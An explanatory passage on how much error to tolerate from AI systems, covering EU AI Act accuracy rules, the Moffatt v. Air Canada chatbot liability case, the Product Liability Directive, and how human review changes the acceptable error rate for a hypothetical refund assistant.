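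The European Union's AI Act doesn't give a number either. Its accuracy rule covers high-risk systems, including some used for biometric identification, recruitment and credit scoring. *Article 15* requires developers to design these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. According to *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

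The best error rate that developers can currently achieve may not be good enough. If the best recruitment tool wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants, a tool that rejects 25% of them is hard to defend, but 10% may still be too many. Lawyers are still working out how to apply the word "appropriate", and *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for it. Meanwhile, the developer is the first to choose the acceptable error rate and the metric. An employer buying such a tool should ask how often it rejects suitable applicants, because a single accuracy figure can hide that.

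The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards that would help developers comply were late. Systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A refund assistant is very unlikely to count as high-risk, so the shop will probably never have to meet this rule.

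### When a single error is a legal wrong

The refund shop can still be liable for its assistant's mistakes. In November 2022, after their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and the airline refused the claim.

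In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, an argument the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt, the customer, had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded him $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

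The airline never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, though people often cite the case as a ruling about generative AI. The tribunal also didn't mention an error rate, so the decision leaves open whether a company could show reasonable care by proving that it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and that mistakes were rare.

That defence might work against a claim of negligence, but a customer wrongly refused a refund has a simpler claim. The shop promised refunds for faulty goods, so it still owes the money, however rare wrong refusals are. The £3,600 that customers lose under the strict setting is better understood as unpaid debt than as a saving. A stated rate could even be used against the shop, as evidence that it knew some refusals would be wrong and gave customers no easy way to appeal.

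Physical harm falls under stricter rules. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault, as the legal blog Inside Privacy explains. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to bring their laws into line, according to the European Parliament.

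A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after sale. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, but a court must presume one if, for example, the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but it cannot exclude its liability through a contract with the injured person.

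An insulin pump whose software chooses each dose might come with instructions stating that one dose in 100,000 will be dangerous. If such a dose injures a patient, the manufacturer can point to the instructions, but the patient can reply that people are entitled to expect a pump to block doses that its maker knows are dangerous. The directive doesn't say whether a court should judge the single dose or the overall rate, so the manufacturer can't assume that staying within its stated rate will protect it. The supplier of the pump's AI model could also be liable if a defect in the model made the pump defective.

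The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work at all. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer who wrongly loses £40 has to rely on other law, such as contract.

### Human review as a reason to accept more errors

Organisations often tolerate a model's mistakes because they expect someone to catch them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed AI systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. The evidence on how well people catch errors is mixed, and most of the detailed figures come from medicine.

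The invented item in the audit of hospital notes was a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. A review of voice technology in healthcare, *For the record*, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to notice, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't there. This suggests the shop's employees would spot a wrong amount in a reply more easily than a missing explanation of how to appeal.

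People do much worse when a model's suggestion influences their judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

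Those figures also show that reviewers can change right answers to wrong ones. In the last 40 cases, the suggestions alone were right 70% of the time. If the radiologists' percentages held for those cases, inexperienced readers would have been right about 62% of the time, which is worse than the suggestions alone, and very experienced readers about 71%, which is hardly better. The experimenters simulated the suggestions and made them wrong unusually often, so these figures may not apply to ordinary practice.

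*Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes that it is difficult to give reviewers meaningful assistance. It reports two studies in which people judged answers with help from an AI system that they knew was usually but not always right.

### What changes when review stops

Let e be the share of the assistant's decisions that are wrong, and c the share of those mistakes that a reviewer corrects. If the reviewer never spoils a right decision, the final error rate is e(1 − c). To keep the final rate at or below 1%, the shop needs

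e ≤ 1% / (1 − c)

The medical figures are only a rough guide to refunds, but they show how much depends on the reviewer:

| Share of mistakes the reviewer corrects | Highest acceptable error rate for the assistant |
|---|---|
| 88%, as for the speech-recognition notes | 8.2% |
| 46%, as for very experienced radiologists | 1.8% |
| 20%, as for inexperienced radiologists | 1.2% |
| None, because nobody reviews | 1% |

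With a reviewer who corrects 88% of mistakes, the shop could use an assistant that is wrong on 8% of emails. If it removed the reviewer, wrong decisions would rise from about 100 to 800 per 10,000 emails, although the assistant hadn't changed. To keep the final rate the same, the shop would need an assistant that made an eighth as many mistakes. More generally, Shaw says the required confidence should rise with automation and the consequences of failure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers from the agent reliability study, says an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for work with a person in the loop but inadequate for full automation.

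If the shop's reviewer corrects only 20% of mistakes, removing the reviewer makes little difference to customers, but the shop shouldn't have relied on such a weak review to justify a higher error rate. It can measure c by slipping known mistakes into the reviewer's queue. If the reviewer corrects 60 out of 100, the assistant may be wrong on at most 2.5% of emails.

The shop could also have staff review only some decisions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by just 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. The second system may have given clearer signs of which outputs were likely to be wrong. For a shop with 10,000 emails a month, the difference would be 960 emails, or 32 hours of staff time at two minutes each.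 When choosing between two assistants, the shop should compare how much review each one needs as well as how often each one is right.
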